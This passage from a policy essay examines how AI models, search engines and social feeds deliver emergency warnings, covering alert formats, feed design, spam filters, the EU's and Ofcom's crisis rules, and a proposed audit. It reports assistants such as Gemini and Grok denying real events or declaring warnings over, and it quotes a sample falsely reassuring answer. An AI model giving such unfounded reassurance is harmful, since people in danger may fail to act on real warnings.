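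More searching won't help if the search fails and the model takes the empty result as evidence that nothing happened, as Gemini may have done when it denied a magnitude 8.8 earthquake. One possible but unproven fix is for the software to run a second search that should always find something, such as a national broadcaster's latest headlines. If that also came back empty, the assistant should tell the user that it can't check the web at the moment.

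### Reading official alerts directly

An assistant can get official warnings without a web search. Many authorities issue them in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a shared format that software can read. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) sets out the format, and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, adopted it in *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014). An authority writes one message, which can activate many different warning systems.

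A CAP message has up to four kinds of part. The example imagines the sheriff extending the Quarry Road evacuation at 14:40.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Identifier, sender, time sent, whether it is real or a test, links to earlier messages | Message 2 from the sheriff, 14:40, real, updates message 1 |
| Info | Urgency, severity, certainty, instructions, expiry time | Immediate, extreme, observed; "Leave now"; expires 20:00 |
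| Area | A shape on the map, or a description or code | Everything east of School Lane |
| Resource | An optional image or sound file | Map of open roads |

An assistant's software could check the alert feed every minute. It would discard tests, keep the messages whose area includes the user's address, apply updates and cancellations, and show the remaining instructions unchanged. The woman on Quarry Road could then learn of the 14:00 order by 14:01. If the software had only her rough location, it should show every alert nearby and prompt her for her street.

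The identifiers would also help prevent false all-clears. An assistant should report a warning as cancelled only if it has found a cancellation from the authority that refers to that warning and covers the user's location. Grok's claim that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over would have failed this test. Expiry is weaker evidence of safety than cancellation, since an authority may be late in renewing an alert. After 20:00, the assistant should say that the order has expired and that it has found no renewal or cancellation.

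CAP's developers tested it in Virginia and California in 2002 and 2003, but those trials don't show how well an assistant would use it. Companies would probably need to build a separate connection for CAP, because its messages are normally in XML, which OpenAI's page-opening software rejected in the tests by Chen and colleagues. CAP also can't help with Mill Lane, where no authority will issue an alert, and it would pass on any mistake in the original message.

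A search page or assistant can also show the official warning in a panel above its own answer, which keeps the model from rewording it. The answer below must not contradict the warning. When users complained about Google's tsunami summaries, the company's spokesman pointed to such a panel, but he didn't say how many people saw it or whether it changed what they did.

### One answer, before and after

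At 18:50 the man at work asks whether the power is out on Mill Lane. A poor answer would be: "No, there is no power cut on Mill Lane. Engineers restored power there in February."

A better answer would be: "I found no report of a power cut on Mill Lane, but the newest page I could read is the utility's outage list from 18:20, which wouldn't show a later fault. You can check by calling the utility's fault line or someone on the street." The answer should include the fault line's number. If the man has mentioned his father's oxygen machine, it should also tell him to get someone to check on his father immediately.

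The better answer gives him the age of the evidence and a next step, though it contains no more information about the fault. It must show when the utility last updated the list, because the time of the search would make an old copy look new. If the software can't find the update time, the answer should list it as unknown.

Cal Fire's chatbot provided a small, informal trial of telling users the date of the evidence when it gave an old figure for the Ranch Fire along with the figure's date. There is less evidence on how people respond to "I found no report". Some may still take it to mean "no", so telling them where to check matters as much as the wording.

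Companies may also have a reason to avoid saying that a report is unconfirmed, even when that is the better answer, because the Stanford audit and one of NewsGuard's measures would have counted it as a failure. A test for emergencies should give credit for that answer when nothing could be found and mark it down when a clear official warning was available.

### Local feeds and warnings that expire

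A feed could offer a local mode that shows residents' warnings newest first, including those from people the user doesn't follow. It would need to leave out ordinary posts. If people in a town publish 200 posts an hour during a flood and 20 of them are warnings, the newest 25 posts cover only seven and a half minutes, while the newest 25 warnings cover an hour and a quarter.

People who post warnings could also choose an expiry time. The resident who expects the Bridge Street car park to flood at 17:20 would set the warning to expire then. A driver who opened the local mode at 17:05 would see the warning above the argument about the swimming pool. At 18:30 the driver would see the new warning about the school first, and the car park post would be further down and marked as expired. Removing the expired post would be riskier, because the resident may have guessed the time wrong.

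The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, according to a European Parliament summary. That feed doesn't have to be local or put new posts first, so a platform could comply by showing everyone the same popular posts.

Beaty proposes a "crisis mode" that would put official alerts at the top of feeds, slow the spread of posts containing hazard words in the affected area, and make people click through a notice before reposting unverified claims. The last two measures would also slow genuine warnings. Suppose they halve *k*, the number of new viewers that each viewer brings, for two posts that each start with 100 viewers. A rumour with a *k* of 1.1, which would otherwise keep growing, would stop at about 220 people. A local warning with a *k* of 0.9 would reach about 180 people instead of 1,000. A local mode could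 make up for some of that loss, because residents wouldn't depend on reposts to see the warning.

Corrections can also come too late. Beaty notes that viral posts can receive half their engagement in under two hours. With a half-life of two hours, a correction added after four hours would miss three-quarters of the engagement. He therefore suggests notifying accounts that have already seen a false post. He also wants platforms to stop paying authors for unverified posts that spread quickly in a crisis, which would remove one reason to invent such posts without hiding anyone's warnings. Beaty gives no trial results for either proposal.

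### Who should be exempt from the spam filter?

Platforms could exempt public agencies and volunteers with a good record from spam-filter rules triggered by frequent posting and repeated links. X set a partial precedent by giving public agencies free API access, but it did not include volunteers.

A fixed list would also leave out most witnesses. In the earlier wildfire example, the filter removed 500 of about 10,000 genuine posts. If accounts on the list wrote 2,000 of those 10,000 posts, the exemption would save about 100, and the filter would still remove about 400. The posts it saved might have the most readers, but the first person to see a fire is often someone who has never posted a warning.

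A list can also protect false information. Someone could hack a listed account, and an official can make an honest mistake, as the county emergency manager in Alabama did with the chatbot's graphic. Whoever controls the list could keep critics off it. In Shanghai, a list chosen by the authorities would hardly have protected residents who posted that they had no food.

Platforms could instead make the filter's mistakes less harmful for everyone. If the filter flags a post about an emergency, the platform could stop recommending it to strangers but leave it visible to followers and local group members until a person reviews it, though some spam would stay up longer. The platform should also notify the author as soon as it removes or restricts a post. With a notification, Danilla Sands might have replaced her fire warning in a minute or two instead of 35.

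### What agencies can publish

An agency can put the whole warning in its post, as the unofficial page NSW Incident Alerts did during the Australian floods, instead of sending people to an app. For Quarry Road, the post could read: "Tuesday 3 June, 14:00. Everyone on or east of Quarry Road must leave now. Take Station Road south. Next update by 14:30." The date and place should come first because a screenshot or search extract may include little else.

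The agency should publish the same words as ordinary text on its website, beside any map, because assistants may be unable to read a map that depends on JavaScript. It should allow search crawlers well before an emergency, since a change in permission can take about a day to take effect. When a warning ends, the page should name the event and give the time the warning ended. "No tsunami threat to Hawaii from the 29 July 2025 Kamchatka earthquake" would be much harder to apply to the wrong tsunami than just "all clear".

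Utilities can also publish sooner. On Mill Lane, signals from electronic meters reached the control room before the outage map changed at 18:58. The company could automatically post "Several homes on Mill Lane may have lost power; we are checking" once three or more nearby meters stopped reporting. The notice should say that the outage is unconfirmed, because a communications fault could also trigger it.

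Broadcast and phone alerts are still worth keeping because they don't depend on a search or a ranking. Agencies may also need to help people receive them. Straight Arrow News' *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* reports that Washington State's emergency managers advise residents to look for "public safety messages" in their phone settings and switch them on. Agencies could send a similar reminder before the fire or flood season at little cost.

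### The EU's crisis rules and ChatGPT

Two articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA) deal with crises. Article 36, reproduced in Prighter's *Crisis response mechanism*, lets the European Commission order very large platforms and search engines to assess whether they contribute significantly to a serious threat, and to limit that contribution. The Commission first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators. The order can last three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

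Article 36 does not suit most local emergencies, because the threat must affect public security or health across the EU or in significant parts of it. The Iberian blackout might have qualified, but it ended in less than a day, probably before the board and the Commission could have acted. It is also unclear whether a feed "contributes" to a flood by showing a warning late. Beaty says that platforms can be required to boost official information under Article 36, but the provision lets the company choose the measures.

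Article 48 looks more useful. It provides for voluntary agreements between the Commission and platforms, according to the text in Prighter's *Crisis protocols*. These can include showing official information prominently, naming a contact for emergencies and assigning more resources to moderation. The circumstances must still be extraordinary, but the article sets no minimum area, so an agreement could in principle cover a severe regional flood. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission was preparing a crisis protocol in November 2025. Its stated purpose was to coordinate responses to major information manipulation, which is a different problem from people not seeing warnings.

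On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA's additional obligations for the largest services, which include assessing and reducing risks to public security. Google and Bing are the only other search engines with this designation, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Classifies ChatGPT As A Search Engine*, so Claude and Perplexity don't have it.

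The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search function is clearly covered, but that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment. During an emergency, ChatGPT may answer without searching, which is probably why it denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro. A risk assessment limited to answers that used search would miss these errors.

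### Ofcom's definition of a crisis

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published its *Crisis response protocol* on 9 June 2026. It recommends that certain social media and other user-to-user services prepare a written crisis plan, with warning signs to monitor and a response team. After each crisis, or after 90 days if that comes sooner, the company should review and record how the plan worked. Large services should also open a direct channel for law enforcement to contact them.

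A crisis can be local under Ofcom's definition, but it must be closely linked to a significant increase in illegal content or content harmful to children. Several groups asked Ofcom to include environmental disasters, and some wanted the measures to cover misinformation, search services and generative AI. Ofcom declined, saying the Online Safety Act doesn't let it use these codes to cover disasters without a direct link to such content, or misinformation that is lawful and not harmful to children. It also saw limited evidence that search services spread harmful material in the same way. An AI assistant is covered only if it works as a user-to-user service and meets the other criteria.

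The measures would therefore cover a riot organised online but not a flood warning that a feed shows three hours late. Extending them to the flood would probably take a change in the law. The contact channel is for law enforcement, so a water company or a volunteer fire page would have no right to use it when a filter removes a warning.

Ofcom's measures could make wrongful removals more common. Its examples of a crisis response include keyword searches and other moderation technology, which might catch residents' posts about a fire that rioters had started. The review that companies must carry out could reveal such mistakes, but Ofcom doesn't require them to publish it. In its submission to the consultation, Full Fact asked for more, including priority for high-quality information during incidents.

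The government laid the measures before Parliament on 18 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology laid before Parliament* (2026). If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue them, and they take effect 21 days later. *Online Safety* (2026), an Ofcom page updated on 16 November, lists the crisis measure among those Ofcom has accelerated but gives no date for it to take effect. Even after the measures take effect, companies can choose other ways to meet their legal duties.

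### An audit during real alerts

Regulators and companies would have better evidence for choosing between these remedies if researchers tested assistants during real emergencies. Researchers would need to compare answers with official alerts, as the earlier test of severe-weather guidance did, and also measure delay by asking the same local questions repeatedly while an alert was in force.

Researchers could watch CAP feeds and select alerts at random, with enough from small towns as well as cities. When an alert began, their software would ask each assistant about an address inside the warning area and another just outside it, repeating the questions every five minutes until an hour after the alert ended. Some questions would include a time cue or a false premise, and others would be as short as "Is there a fire near me?" The researchers should use the ordinary consumer apps and ask about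 the same addresses on quiet days to detect false alarms.

They would compare each answer with the official record for that minute. If the sheriff lifted the order at 17:30, answers about the woman's house on Quarry Road might score as follows.

| Time | Official position | Answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13:55 | No order | "I found no order as of 13:50" | Correct |
| 14:05 | Leave | "There is no evacuation order" | False reassurance |
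| 14:10 | Leave | "I found no order as of 13:50; check with the sheriff" | Late, but gives a useful next step |
| 14:20 | Leave | "Leave now", with the sheriff's notice | Correct |
| 17:40 | Order lifted | "Leave now" | Out-of-date alarm |

The researchers would mainly measure the time from the first official notice to the first correct answer, and the share of the alert during which the assistant gave false reassurance. They should also check whether each citation supports the answer. For power cuts, they would need the utility's records of when each fault began, because the first public notice may come much later.

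The audit would also replace some of the assumptions in this kind of reasoning with measurements. The share of alerts that a search could find after 10, 20 or 30 minutes would give an estimate of *r*, which determines how much a search that finds nothing should reassure anyone. Comparing the assistants minute by minute would show how often they all missed the same event, and so how much checking a second assistant helps.

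Answers about the same fire aren't independent, so the precision of a measured error rate depends mainly on how many alerts are tested. If an assistant gave no false reassurance in 60 separate alerts, the true rate per alert could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 alerts, all without false reassurance. With four assistants, three questions and 36 rounds per alert, testing 300 alerts would produce about 130,000 answers for the addresses inside the warning areas alone. Software could grade most of them, with people checking a sample and every apparent case of false reassurance.

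The audit's questions could also affect the answers residents get. Because assistants share stored copies of pages between users, a researcher's question at 14:05 could store a copy that is out of date when a resident asks at 14:10, or replace an older copy that the resident would otherwise have received. To estimate this effect, the researchers could ask only once during some alerts, at a random time, and compare those answers with the ones from alerts during which they ask repeatedly.

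Feeds would need a different method because each person sees different posts. Volunteers in at-risk areas could install software that records when a warning first appears on their screens. Researchers would then count how many volunteers saw the warning before it expired and how many never saw it.

From January 2027, the DSA should make part of this work easier. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks such as those to public security. These researchers could ask for records of when ChatGPT ran a search, which would help distinguish skipped searches from failed ones. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.
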